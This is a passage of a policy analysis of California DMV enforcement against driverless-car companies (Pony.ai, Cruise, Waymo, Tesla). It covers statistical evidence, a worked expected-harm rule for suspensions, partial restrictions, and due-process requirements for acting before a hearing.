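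How the DMV chose the data also matters. If the department checks ten kinds of incident for each of the four companies with deployment permits, and expects two of each kind per company, there is about an even chance that at least one of the 40 counts will reach six by luck. Noticing a bad week and then choosing dates that begin and end with it is similarly misleading. A regulator can avoid much of this by naming the kind of incident and the period in advance, then checking whether the pattern continues in new data.

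A rise in reports may also reflect better reporting. California police could not issue their new notices until July 2026, so some incidents that would have gone unrecorded in June would be recorded in July. If the old system recorded only half of the incursions and the new one records them all, the DMV should expect four reports instead of two, and it would receive six or more about 21% of the time.

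Incidents may not be independent either. If all three Waymo cars entered the Highway 101 closure because of one missing map update, the three incursions were closer to one failure than to three. Counting each car separately would exaggerate the evidence that failures had become more frequent. The number of cars still matters for judging the danger, since three cars can hit more people than one.

Software changes can make the figures misleading in either direction. Six incursions before an update may be weak evidence of how the cars drive now, and so may a year of safe driving if an update introduced a fault last week. The DMV should ask for the software version involved in each incident and separate the miles driven before and after an update. It should also ask what changed, since an update to the passenger app probably doesn't affect how a car handles traffic cones.

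A low probability in a Poisson test is therefore a good reason to investigate, but weak grounds for suspending a permit. A recording of a car ignoring clearly visible barriers may be better evidence than the count.

### An illustrative rule for suspending

A regulator often has to act before it knows whether a fault is real. One illustrative rule, which no California regulation contains, is to suspend when:

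*p* × *H* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability that the system has a serious fault, *H* is the harm that suspension would prevent during the review if the fault is real, and *C* is the harm that suspension would cause, which should include any injuries that result when passengers switch to more dangerous cars.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a driverless fleet drives one million miles a week and a review will take four weeks. The regulator estimates a 20% chance of a fault that would cause one extra severe injury per million miles. Without the fault, the driverless cars cause 0.05 severe injuries per million miles, while human drivers cause 0.2. If the fleet is suspended during the review, every passenger switches to a human-driven car. Lost trips, lost income and other harms are equivalent to 0.1 severe injuries.

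| Expected severe injuries, or equivalent, over four weeks | Cars keep running | Cars suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crashes | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Suspected fault | 0.8 | 0 |
| Lost trips, income and other costs | 0 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.9 |

In the formula, *p* × *H* is 0.2 × 4, or 0.8. *C*, the downside of suspension, is 0.7, made up of 0.6 extra injuries from human driving and 0.1 for everything else. Suspension is therefore slightly better. The break-even chance of a fault is 17.5%, so if the chance were 10%, it would be better to let the cars run.

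The answer depends mainly on how safe the cars are apart from the suspected fault. If they were only as safe as human drivers, passengers would face no extra danger by switching to human-driven cars, and the break-even point would fall to 2.5%. A company therefore has a good argument for keeping its cars on the road while the regulator investigates a doubtful fault if it has strong evidence that they are safer than human drivers, and a much weaker argument if it doesn't.

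The calculation also assumes that every passenger switches to a human-driven car. Some would take a train or stay at home, which would reduce the injuries caused by the suspension. Others might drive after drinking, which would increase them.

A longer review barely changes the result, because it increases both the harm from the fault and the harm from switching. But under California's definition of an imminent hazard, a longer investigation makes an immediate order easier to justify. The definition does not include what passengers would do instead.

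The rule also conflicts with the standard of proof. It can favor suspending a permit when a fault is only 20% likely, but a preponderance of the evidence means more than 50%. The DMV would lose if it had to prove that the fault existed. It could argue instead that driving with a 20% chance of such a fault is itself an unreasonable risk. That argument seems right in principle, though a hearing officer might want firmer evidence. Under the British Act, the government could suspend a permit on suspicion while it looked for that evidence.

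An obvious weakness of the formula is that nobody will know *p* precisely. An official who wants to suspend a permit can choose 30%, and a company that wants to keep it can choose 3%. The rule is still useful because both sides must state their assumptions, and the regulator can see which disagreements would change the decision. In this example, the decision depends on whether *p* is 10% or 20%, but it is the same at 40% and 60%.

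### Why failed fixes and dishonesty matter so much

After a company says it has fixed a fault, a few more incidents can be strong evidence that the fix failed. Suppose a fleet averaged two work-zone incursions per quarter, and a successful fix would cut that by 90%, to 0.2. The regulator is 80% confident that the fix worked, but two more incursions occur in the next quarter.

Two or more incursions would occur about 59% of the time if the fix had done nothing, but only 1.8% of the time if it had worked. By Bayes' theorem, seeing that many incursions lowers the probability that the fix worked from 80% to about 11%. The regulator can learn this without waiting for hundreds of millions of miles of driving. It also avoids much of the problem of choosing a pattern after seeing the data, because the company said in advance which fault it had fixed.

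A failed fix also makes the company's next explanation less convincing, because it may have misunderstood the cause or tested the repair badly. The DMV's November order against Waymo followed corrective actions that had not worked. It was the second halt to the company's freeway rides in California that year, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

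The regulator still has to check whether the new incident comes from the same fault. Besides the construction closure, the DMV cited an incident on Highway 280 involving police vehicles, and a video showed a Waymo car trying to pass officers who were slowing traffic. That behavior is dangerous, but it does not show that a repair for construction zones failed. The incidents might share a cause, such as poor recognition of unusual lane closures, and the company's data could help the regulator find out.

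Dishonesty is often easier to prove than a dangerous driving fault. The DMV can compare a company's written account with the full recording of a crash, without estimating a crash rate or waiting for another incident. A false or incomplete account also gives the department reason to doubt the rest of the evidence, most of which comes from the company.

A company that lies about a minor crash may still have safe cars, and removing them from the road could put passengers in more danger for a time. But the regulator may not be able to tell reliably whether the cars are safe until it has checked the company's other reports. A temporary suspension for deliberately misrepresenting safety is therefore easier to justify than a permanent one.

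Honest errors need different treatment. A company that investigates thoroughly and sends detailed reports has more chances to make a mistake than one that writes as little as possible. If the DMV threatened a permit over every wrong figure, companies would probably let lawyers remove anything uncertain from their reports. The department would do better to accept prompt corrections and save its strongest response for companies that knowingly mislead it or repeatedly fail to correct their figures.

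## Choosing between full suspension and partial restriction

Once the California DMV has grounds to act, it must decide how much of a company's permission to take away. It suspended or revoked permits held by Pony.ai and Cruise, and restricted Waymo's.

### Pony.ai, 2021 to 2022

On October 28, 2021, a Pony.ai test car with nobody at the wheel hit a center divider and a traffic sign after it turned onto Fremont Boulevard in Fremont, California, and began to change lanes. The car was driving itself at the time, according to the crash report quoted by The Robot Report. It injured nobody and hit no other vehicle.

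Pony.ai explained the cause in a filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022). A software check on the car's location wrongly flagged a tiny rounding error as a mismatch and shut down the driving system. Less than two and a half seconds later, the car's momentum carried it into the sign. The company corrected the code that evening and updated every affected car the next day.

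The DMV suspended Pony.ai's driverless testing permit on November 19, three weeks after the repair. It was the first time California had suspended such a permit, according to South China Morning Post's *California suspends Pony.ai’s driverless testing permit after solo collision*. In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *California Halts Pony.ai’s Driverless Testing Permit After Accident* (2021), the DMV mentioned the collision but did not explain why it justified a suspension.

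Pony.ai had already corrected the rounding error in its cars, but when the driving system shut down in a moving car, nothing else had brought the car to a safe stop. Correcting one faulty check did not prove that another false alarm couldn't have the same effect. That would have been a good reason to keep even the repaired cars off the road until Pony.ai showed what happens when the main system fails. The suspension also caused the public very little inconvenience, because Pony.ai was only testing its cars and had no commercial service in California.

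Pony.ai filed the federal recall report much later, on March 3, 2022, after NHTSA told the company on February 24 that it believed the software had a safety defect. The recall put the cause of the crash on the public record but didn't change any vehicles on the road, because the three driving systems it covered had been repaired four months earlier. Three weeks after the filing, NHTSA (2022) opened an audit of whether Pony.ai had reported the crash accurately and on time. The company had sent its first report 15 days after the crash and three more by mid-December.

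In May 2022 Pony.ai lost its other California permit, the one for testing with a safety driver. While reviewing the company's renewal application, the DMV found numerous traffic violations on the records of active safety drivers. Wessling (2022) reported in *California DMV suspends another Pony.ai test permit* that the concerns involved three of the company's 71 drivers.

The DMV revoked the permit, although Wessling's headline used the word "suspends." UPI (2022) quoted a DMV spokesperson as saying the department was "revoking the permit, effective immediately." The DMV had therefore used a harsher word for a case about three drivers' records than for a crash.

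A narrower order could have barred those three drivers and required Pony.ai to prove it was checking everyone else's record. The best argument for going further is that a safety driver is the main protection when a test car makes a mistake, so a company that does not check its drivers may be running the whole test program carelessly. But the DMV could find out fairly directly how far the problem went, because it could examine the records of all 71 drivers itself.

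The California State Assembly's briefing is unclear about the order of events, but it indicates that Pony.ai regained permission to test with a safety driver by the end of 2022. The revocation lasted about seven months, shorter than Cruise's suspension, which never ended. Pony.ai has since moved its operations out of California.

### Cruise, 2023

In August 2023, Cruise cars froze at intersections and got in the way of emergency crews. The DMV asked the company to halve its fleet while the department investigated. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

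About six weeks later, on the evening of October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk and knocked the person into the path of a Cruise car. According to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the Cruise car braked hard but ran over the pedestrian before stopping. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, traveling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles per hour.

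The DMV based its safety finding on the car's second movement. A car that has just hit someone should normally stay where it is, but this one followed a routine meant for clearing the road after a minor collision. The DMV did not blame Cruise for the first impact, which a careful human driver might also have failed to avoid.

Cruise met with the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from the company mentioned that the car had moved again. The department learned about the dragging from another government agency. It asked for the rest of the video and received it on October 13. Cruise maintained that it had shown officials the full video.

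On October 24 the DMV suspended two of Cruise's permits, effective immediately. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four grounds, two for each permit:

- For the deployment permit, the DMV found that the cars were not safe for the public's operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.
- For the driverless testing permit, it found that Cruise's acts or omissions made testing an unreasonable risk and that public safety required an immediate suspension.

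The car in the crash was operating under the deployment permit. California DMV (2023) said in its order on the driverless testing permit that Cruise's test cars might behave the same way. The department left in place a third permit, for testing with a safety driver.

Even under the old rules, the DMV could take away part of a company's permission by choosing which permits to suspend. It could in effect require a human at the wheel, but only by ending the company's driverless taxi service, because a testing permit does not allow such a service.

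The DMV wrote that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability" to respond safely after hitting a pedestrian. It acted after one crash, without an estimate of how often the fault would recur. It also treated Cruise's silence about the dragging as a misrepresentation, without finding that anyone had lied. Regulators can now cite this order against a company that argues for a narrow meaning of "misrepresented."

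### What the Cruise inquiry found

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response to the crash. The firm reported in January 2024 that employees had meant to show officials the full video, but that internet problems had probably kept officials at some meetings from seeing all of it clearly. The employees let the video "speak for itself" and did not describe the dragging aloud. More than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging before the meetings that morning.

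The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials. It did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators. The firm had a reason to be lenient because Cruise was paying it, though its conclusions were unflattering.

The inquiry and the DMV disagreed less than it seemed from the public argument. Nobody from Cruise told the DMV that a Cruise car had dragged a person 20 feet, whether the video froze or someone stopped it. Whether Cruise meant to withhold this mattered more for punishment than for deciding whether to rely on the company's other reports.

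The penalties came later and were small. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the CPUC $112,500 for failing to provide full information promptly, and NHTSA $1.5 million for crash reports that left out the dragging. Later that year it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. The total was about $2.1 million. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so losing the permits mattered far more than the fines.

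Cruise had a fix for the driving fault fairly quickly. In November 2023 it recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay put after this kind of crash, but it did not get its driverless permits back. In December 2024 General Motors announced it would stop funding the robotaxi business. The Assembly's briefing dates this announcement to October, and adds that the company confirmed in February 2025 that the passenger service would not return. General Motors kept some of the technology for driver assistance in its own cars.

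The long gap between the software repair and the end of the service suggests that the fault was only part of the problem. Cruise also had to rebuild its management and credibility while earning no driverless fares, and General Motors had to keep funding it. A suspension with no set end date can therefore have the same effect as a permanent ban if the owner stops funding the operator.

### The voluntary cut and what replaced it

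California's new powers mirror the fleet cut of August 2023, which the DMV had to request because it could not order one.

Cruise had good reason to agree, because the DMV could threaten to suspend the permit. But if Cruise had refused, the department would have had to choose between doing nothing and taking every Cruise car off the road. The agreement also lacked the protections of a formal order, since the DMV did not have to establish a legal ground and Cruise had no hearing at which to dispute one.

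A bargain like this can start within days, and a company may share more information when it isn't preparing for a hearing. But it risks favoring companies that negotiate well and leaving outsiders unable to tell whether the regulator got enough.

Section 228.22 of California's 2026 deployment rules now lets the DMV use "incremental enforcement measures" when it decides that the circumstances do not require a full suspension or revocation. The section names four kinds of restriction, and the department can combine them or impose others.

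| Restriction | Most useful against | Least useful against |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer cars | Problems that grow with the number of cars, such as blocked streets | A dangerous fault that any single car could have |
| Smaller operational design domain | Faults tied to a kind of road, an area or the weather | Faults that could appear anywhere |
| Shorter hours | Faults tied to darkness or heavy traffic | Faults unrelated to the time of day |
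| A test driver or support person on board | Faults that someone has time to notice and correct | Sudden failures, and dishonesty by the company |

A smaller fleet suited the August problem well. Halving a fleet from 300 cars to 150 should roughly halve the number of incidents that one car causes by itself. Blockages in which cars get in each other's way should fall by more, because the number of possible pairs of cars drops by about three-quarters, from 44,850 to 11,175.

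The same cut did little about the October problem. With half as many cars, Cruise was less likely to have one at Fifth and Market Streets that night, but any car there would have run the same software and dragged the pedestrian just as far. Nobody had discovered that fault in August, so the DMV could not have aimed a restriction at it then.

If the 2026 rules had been in force in October 2023, the DMV would still have had a strong case for a full suspension. A pedestrian can end up under a car on almost any street at any hour, so limits on roads or hours would have left most of the danger in place. Requiring a test driver is the only listed restriction that would have dealt directly with the fault, because the driver could have stopped the car from pulling over. But it would not have dealt with the DMV's doubts about Cruise's honesty.

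Having a person on board does not protect against some failures. Pony.ai's car crashed about two and a half seconds after its system shut down, and at 30 miles per hour a car covers 110 feet in that time. An alert driver might have reacted in time, but many drivers would not have. The rules also allow the DMV to require "support personnel" instead of a test driver, who can help passengers and restart a stranded car but may not be able to steer it.

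### Gaps in the new rules

Section 228.22 does not require the DMV to choose the narrowest restriction that would work. A hearing covers only the listed grounds, so the company cannot argue there that a night-time ban would have been enough. A California court could review the choice afterwards, though courts generally leave the size of a penalty to the agency unless the agency has clearly abused its discretion.

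Another provision has stranger wording. After a suspension, revocation or restriction, the manufacturer must stop "all further deployments of affected autonomous vehicles" with the "affected" feature switched on until the DMV is satisfied. This makes sense for a suspension, but read literally, it could also turn a freeway restriction into a ban from every street, since the same driving system operates the car on both. The DMV clearly doesn't read it that way, because it allowed Waymo to keep operating on ordinary streets. Amending the provision would be better than depending on that reading.

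Some restrictions are also much easier to check than others. If Waymo's cars are barred from freeways, anyone driving on one can see a violation. A limit on the number of cars in a district is harder to verify from the street. The quarterly mileage reports give the total miles each car drove by itself, without breaking them down by road or hour, so the DMV could not use them to detect a breach and would need to ask for trip records.

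Limits on fleet size suit taxis better than privately owned cars. A taxi company can keep half its cars in the depot, but a manufacturer could hardly disable self-driving for half its customers. For privately owned cars, limits on roads, weather or hours would be fairer, and the manufacturer could usually apply them through software. It must also tell every affected owner about the restriction and the reason for it.

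### Waymo, 2026

Waymo began offering freeway trips in Los Angeles in November 2025. On May 18, 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones on California freeways, according to the DMV's statement to KQED. That month, the company stopped freeway rides in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami.

In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis to stop them from driving into highway construction zones. Potter reported that the recall filing described more than a dozen cases of robotaxis entering closed freeway work zones. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) recounts that Waymo updated its software and resumed freeway rides in late July.

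The DMV has since referred to "prior restrictions" following the May incidents. These were probably a pause that Waymo imposed on itself, perhaps in agreement with the department, since the Assembly's June 8 briefing mentioned no DMV action against the company. If so, Waymo could decide for itself when its cars were ready to return.

The open recall would also have allowed the DMV to suspend the recalled cars immediately, but that power applies to particular vehicles wherever they drive. Using it to deal with a freeway fault would have taken the same cars off city streets too.

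The three-car incursion on Highway 101 near Burlingame happened on November 5. The incident with highway patrol officers on Interstate 280 followed the next day. Video showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo car to make it slow down.

The DMV restricted Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits on November 11, six days after the Burlingame incident. After the Pony.ai and Cruise crashes, it had taken 22 days each time to suspend a permit. Three cases are too few to show that restrictions are generally faster, and the DMV could already draw on Waymo's record since May. Still, a regulator can more easily justify acting quickly when most of the service will continue.

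The public did not hear about the order for almost another week, until the DMV announced it on November 17, Paoletto reported. The delay mattered less than it would have for a secret fleet limit, because passengers could see their cars avoiding freeways. But road crews and other drivers had an interest in knowing, and it is hard to see what the department gained by waiting.

Waymo went further than the order required by also suspending its driverless freeway rides outside California, where the DMV has no authority. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin as the areas where the company had allowed freeway driving. Waymo told Potter's publication that it was still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

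Waymo's pause in other states was sensible, since road workers in Phoenix face the same risk as those in Burlingame. It probably also served the company's interests, because a serious injury in Arizona would have been very hard to defend after California had called the same driving an imminent hazard. One state's order can therefore affect the whole country, but Waymo can lift its own pause in the other states whenever it likes.

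The company called the incidents "largely isolated," which is hard to reconcile with a recall that described more than a dozen incursions and a new one involving three cars at once.

To return to California's freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that covers construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The DMV has not said how long its review will take, and there was no public sign by early December 2026 that it had lifted the order.

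### Why the DMV chose freeways

The DMV could have restricted Waymo more narrowly, by banning it from freeways only at night, when road crews do much of their work, or by banning it only from roads with scheduled closures. Either ban would have allowed many harmless trips to continue.

But a ban limited to scheduled closures depends on an accurate, current list of them. It would miss emergency repairs, crashes and traffic breaks, which can happen at any hour. A ban on all freeway driving covered both November incidents without the DMV first having to work out whether they had the same cause.

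City streets have construction zones too, so the restriction could also be too narrow. Cars usually travel more slowly there, so they have more time to stop and a collision is less likely to kill someone. That is a reason to treat freeways as more urgent, but it does not show that Waymo's cars handle cones and barriers properly in the city. The DMV should ask for the company's records of those encounters.

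### How Waymo's safety record can be true

Waymo claims that its driverless cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. Even if both figures are accurate, the DMV could still be right about freeways.

An average can hide a poor record on one type of road. Suppose human drivers covering the same routes as Waymo's cars would have had 100 serious crashes, two of them on freeways, while Waymo's cars had five, all on freeways. Waymo would have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers overall, but two and a half times as many on freeways.

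Those numbers are invented, and nothing public suggests that Waymo's freeway crashes are that frequent. But most of its driverless record comes from city streets, because it began freeway service late, offered it in only a few areas and paused it for part of 2026. A freeway-only comparison would be a much better answer to the DMV than the 95% figure.

Crash statistics also leave out near misses, such as the three Waymo cars in the Burlingame closure, which hit nobody. Counting "more than a dozen" incursions before the recall and three cars in November, there were at least 16. If each of 16 incursions had a 1% chance of severely injuring someone, there would still be an 85% chance that nobody was severely injured in any of them, so the absence of injuries does not show that the danger was negligible.

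Sixteen harmless incursions would not prove that the danger was small. If the true chance of a severe injury were 17% each time, about one set of 16 in 20 would still pass without one. Waymo can fairly point out that its cars injured nobody, but with so few incursions this is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless.

Safer driving mostly benefits passengers and other people on ordinary streets, while the danger in a closed lane falls mainly on road workers, who did not choose to share their workplace with a driverless taxi. A low average crash rate does not make it acceptable to leave them exposed to a fault the company knows about.

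### Comparing a restriction with a suspension

Waymo's safety record is a much better argument against a full suspension than against a partial restriction. The earlier rule compared only suspending a permit with leaving it in place, but the same method can also be used to evaluate a partial restriction.

This example again uses invented numbers. A fleet drives one million miles a week, a tenth of them on freeways, and a review will take four weeks. The regulator thinks there is a 50% chance of a freeway fault that would cause five extra severe injuries per million freeway miles. As in the earlier example, the driverless cars otherwise cause 0.05 severe injuries per million miles, human drivers cause 0.2, and passengers switch to human-driven cars if the order blocks their trips.

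| Expected severe injuries, or equivalent, over four weeks | No action | Freeway ban | Full suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crashes | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Suspected freeway fault | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Lost trips, income and other costs | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.20 | 0.27 | 0.90 |

The freeway ban is far better than full suspension, which is still better than doing nothing. The ban prevents all the suspected harm while keeping nine-tenths of the driving in the safer cars. Under the old rules, a regulator facing these numbers should have suspended the whole service or negotiated a smaller restriction, as the DMV did with Cruise.

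The example assumes that the fault affects only freeways. Suppose it might also affect city streets, where it would cause one extra severe injury per million miles. The fleet drives 3.6 million miles on those streets during the review, so the fault would cause 3.6 extra severe injuries there. Extending the ban to every street would add 0.63 severe injuries, the difference between the last two totals. The extension would therefore be worthwhile if the chance of a city-street fault were above 17.5% (0.63 divided by 3.6).

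For a real fleet, the regulator should try to estimate that chance before it chooses a boundary. It could ask the company to run recordings of city construction zones through the current software and report every time a car crossed a line of cones. If the cars usually handle those zones well, a freeway ban is enough. If they make the same mistakes at lower speeds, the regulator should widen the restriction, even though nobody has been hurt yet.

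The estimate also depends on whether the regulator can trust the information the company sends. Waymo publicly disputed how serious the incidents were, but the DMV did not accuse it of hiding them. The DMV could not rely on Cruise's account of a single crash, so it had little basis for deciding which streets were safe. A restriction requires more trust than a suspension because the regulator has to believe it knows the limits of the fault.

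## Acting before a hearing

Waymo lost access to California's freeways on November 11, 2026, before any hearing on whether its cars were dangerous there. In less urgent cases, the manufacturer can have its hearing first. The two procedures differ mainly in whether the manufacturer has to stop operating or the public is exposed to a possible danger while the DMV decides.

### California's two procedures

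When the California DMV gives 30 days' notice of an order, a manufacturer that requests a hearing within ten days of receiving the notice gets one before the order takes effect. The request alone does not delay the order, but the DMV must postpone the order if it has not reached a decision by the thirtieth day.

After an immediate order, the manufacturer has five days to ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days. The order remains in force in the meantime, even if the DMV is slow to decide.

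Delay therefore hurts the DMV in the first procedure and the company in the second. After a hearing on a refused permit application, the DMV has 30 days to notify the manufacturer of its decision. The section on suspensions refers to those hearings, but it's unclear whether the 30-day limit applies to suspensions too. If it does, a company that requests a hearing on the fifth day could wait 56 days for a decision (5 + 21 + 30). Otherwise, the wait has no fixed limit. By contrast, in one kind of driver's license suspension covered by FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, the DMV must decide within 15 days of the hearing.

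The 30-day procedure may also have a loophole. The duty to postpone an undecided order is not expressly limited to companies that requested a hearing in the first ten days, so a company could argue that a request on day 29 automatically postpones the order. A hearing officer would probably reject this argument because it would make the ten-day deadline almost pointless, but the DMV should correct the wording.

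Five days is very little time to decide whether to fight a regulator whose goodwill the company needs. If Waymo received its order on November 11, it had until November 16 to request a hearing, one day before the California DMV announced the order. A request on November 16 would have required a hearing by December 7. When the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless testing permit in 2023, the older testing rules gave the company 60 days to request a hearing. A sensible company will now probably request one every time, if only to keep the option open.

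In both procedures, the DMV decides the dispute itself, through its director or an employee. *Administrative Procedures for a Suspension or Revocation of Permit*, in the California Code of Regulations, contains the earlier rules from which the DMV carried this over.

### What the Constitution requires

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to take a person's or company's property without due process of law, which normally means notice and a chance to be heard. The usual test for whether the hearing must come first is from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The court held that the government could stop a man's Social Security disability payments without a full evidentiary hearing beforehand. It weighed three factors:

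- the private interest that the government's action affects
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong decision, and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of those safeguards

Three years later, in *Barry v. Barchi*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered the suspension of a harness-racing trainer's license. A horse trained by John Barchi tested positive for a drug after a race in June 1976. Barchi said he was innocent, and two lie-detector tests supported him. New York still suspended him for 15 days, under a rule presuming that the trainer had either drugged the horse or failed to guard it properly.

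The court treated Barchi's license as property because New York could suspend it only if it showed that someone had drugged the horse and that Barchi was at least negligent. The DMV can likewise suspend a deployment permit only on listed grounds, so the permit is probably property too.

New York could suspend Barchi without first holding a hearing. It needed only probable cause, and a testing official's statement that the horse had been drugged was enough to establish that, even though nobody had yet cross-examined the official. Barchi had also had 16 days' warning and several chances to give investigators his side.

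New York lost the case because state law set no deadline for a hearing once a suspension began and allowed another 30 days for the decision. A trainer could easily serve all 15 days before anyone ruled on the suspension. The court required a prompt hearing that would finish "without appreciable delay." Justice William Brennan, in a separate opinion in *Barry v. Barchi*, pointed to the trial court's finding that even a temporary suspension could irreparably damage a trainer's livelihood.

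In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the court later upheld a law under which a suspended bank officer could wait 90 days between requesting a hearing and getting a decision. But a grand jury had already indicted that officer, so people outside the agency had found probable cause. California's wait of up to 51 days after the request is shorter, but nobody outside the DMV has to examine the evidence before or during that wait.

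### Applying the test to a driverless fleet

A robotaxi company has a great deal to lose while its fleet is off the road. California's permit rules give it no right to recover lost fares if it later wins a hearing, and its customers may not come back. In contrast, a person who won a later hearing about disability payments received all the missed money, according to *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)*, an encyclopedia article on the case.

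A partial restriction disrupts less service. Aguilar Prieto reported that Waymo allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas. After California banned its cars from freeways, Waymo chose to extend the ban to the other states, and it could still serve city streets in all 13 areas.

The risk of a wrong decision depends on what is in dispute. The DMV told KQED that it had found an imminent hazard because of "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. A full hearing would do little to help establish whether three cars entered a closed lane, because recordings can show that. It would be more useful for judging how likely a severe injury was, since experts could reasonably disagree about that.

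A much less burdensome safeguard would be to show the company the proposed finding and give it a day to respond. The DMV acted within a week of the Burlingame incursion and 22 days after the Cruise crash, so one more day would usually make little difference. If the delay would matter, the DMV could skip this step and explain why.

California's interest in acting quickly is stronger than New York's was, because protecting road workers matters more than keeping horse racing honest. Extra hearings would also cost the state very little, since only four companies hold California deployment permits, whereas Social Security deals with huge numbers of claimants. On balance, I think the DMV should be allowed to act first when cars threaten severe injury, but it has hardly any excuse for a slow hearing afterwards.

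### Aircraft, medicines and trading systems

Regulators of other dangerous or fast-moving systems have similar emergency powers, with quite different kinds of review.

| System | Who decides | Ground for acting at once | Speed | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars in California | DMV | Mainly an imminent hazard | Immediate | DMV hearing within 21 days of a request |
| US aviation certificates | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | An emergency affecting air safety | Immediate | Separate board reviews the emergency within 5 days and the whole case within 60 |
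| US medicines | Health secretary | Imminent hazard to public health | Immediate, though the secretary can allow time to adjust | Expedited hearing, then the courts |
| EU trading algorithms | Trading firm or exchange | An emergency, with no formal legal finding | As soon as someone uses the cut-off | No special hearing |

In the United States, pilots, mechanics and airlines need certificates from the FAA. If the FAA orders a certificate revoked, the holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA. An appeal normally keeps the certificate in force until the board decides, but if the FAA declares an emergency, the order takes effect at once.

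The certificate holder then has 48 hours to ask the NTSB whether the emergency is real, and the board must answer within five days. If it finds no emergency, the holder can keep flying during the appeal. Otherwise the holder stays grounded, but the board must decide the whole appeal within 60 days of its filing. The board does not have to accept the FAA's version of the facts.

The five-day review is especially useful because it separates the urgency of the order from the truth of the allegations. The NTSB might think an airline probably broke the rules but can safely keep flying until the appeal is over. In California, a driverless-car company has to wait for the full hearing to dispute either the urgency or the allegations.

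Aviation law gives companies less protection when the FAA grounds every aircraft of one type, which is closer to suspending a whole robotaxi fleet. In March 2019, after two crashes, the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX under a different emergency power. A company can challenge that kind of order in a federal appeals court, but it does not get the NTSB's five-day review.

Drug regulation provides a better example of how to decide whether a hazard is imminent. Phenformin was a diabetes drug that could cause lactic acidosis, an often fatal build-up of acid in the blood. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began ordinary proceedings to withdraw it in 1977, but sales could continue during the proceedings. Under federal drug law, the health secretary can suspend an approval immediately on finding an imminent hazard to public health. The secretary must make this decision personally and offer the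 manufacturer an expedited hearing.

Joseph Califano, then the secretary, used this power against phenformin in July 1977. He considered:

- how severe the harm could be during the ordinary proceedings
- how likely that harm was
- the risk to patients of losing the drug
- the likelihood that the FDA would eventually withdraw it anyway
- whether some other measure could protect the public

This is a better test than California's definition of an imminent hazard, which leaves out the harm people might suffer without the product. Califano gave patients and doctors 90 days to change treatments, even though the hazard was imminent. People with diabetes could be in danger if their treatment stopped overnight. Doctors challenged the order, and a federal judge refused to block it. The FDA withdrew the drug's approval in 1978.

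Phenformin is generally cited as the only approved drug a secretary has used this power against. Requiring a senior official to take personal responsibility probably prevents careless orders, though it may also prevent some justified ones.

Trading algorithms can do damage too quickly for any official to respond. In 2012, faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that use trading algorithms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. Firms must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client behind each order, so they can cancel some orders and leave the rest.

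Exchanges need a similar cut-off function and can use it after a regulator suspends a firm. A cut-off cannot undo completed trades, but the firm can usually start trading again once it has found the fault. A mistaken cut-off therefore does much less harm than a mistaken suspension lasting weeks, so a special hearing is less important.

A driverless-car regulator could similarly require each company to prove that it can withdraw its fleet quickly by ending new trips, taking passengers to a safe place and clearing the road. The cars shouldn't all stop where they are, because they could block traffic, as some did in San Francisco during the December 2025 blackout.

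### The slow route: California's case against Tesla

A company can keep its license for a long time while a dispute goes on, as Tesla did in the DMV's case against its advertising. The DMV accused Tesla of using the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving to suggest that its cars could drive themselves, when a driver had to supervise them. The case concerned the ordinary licenses that Tesla needs to make and sell cars in California, so the rules for deployment permits did not apply.

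| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | Tesla begins the advertising at issue |
| July 2022 | First DMV complaints |
| June 2024 | Judge refuses to dismiss the case |
| July 21–25, 2025 | Hearing |
| November 20, 2025 | Judge proposes 30-day suspensions of both licenses |
| December 16, 2025 | DMV finds a violation but puts the suspensions on hold |
| February 17, 2026 | DMV announces that Tesla has complied |

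The start date is slightly uncertain because KSL's *California regulator claims Tesla falsely advertised Autopilot, Full Self-Driving* reported on complaints dated July 28, while the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) says the department filed its accusations in November 2023. The November 2023 date may refer to an amended version.

A judge from the state's Office of Administrative Hearings, which is separate from the DMV, heard the case. According to Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*, these judges hear evidence and read both sides' filings in a process simpler than a full trial.

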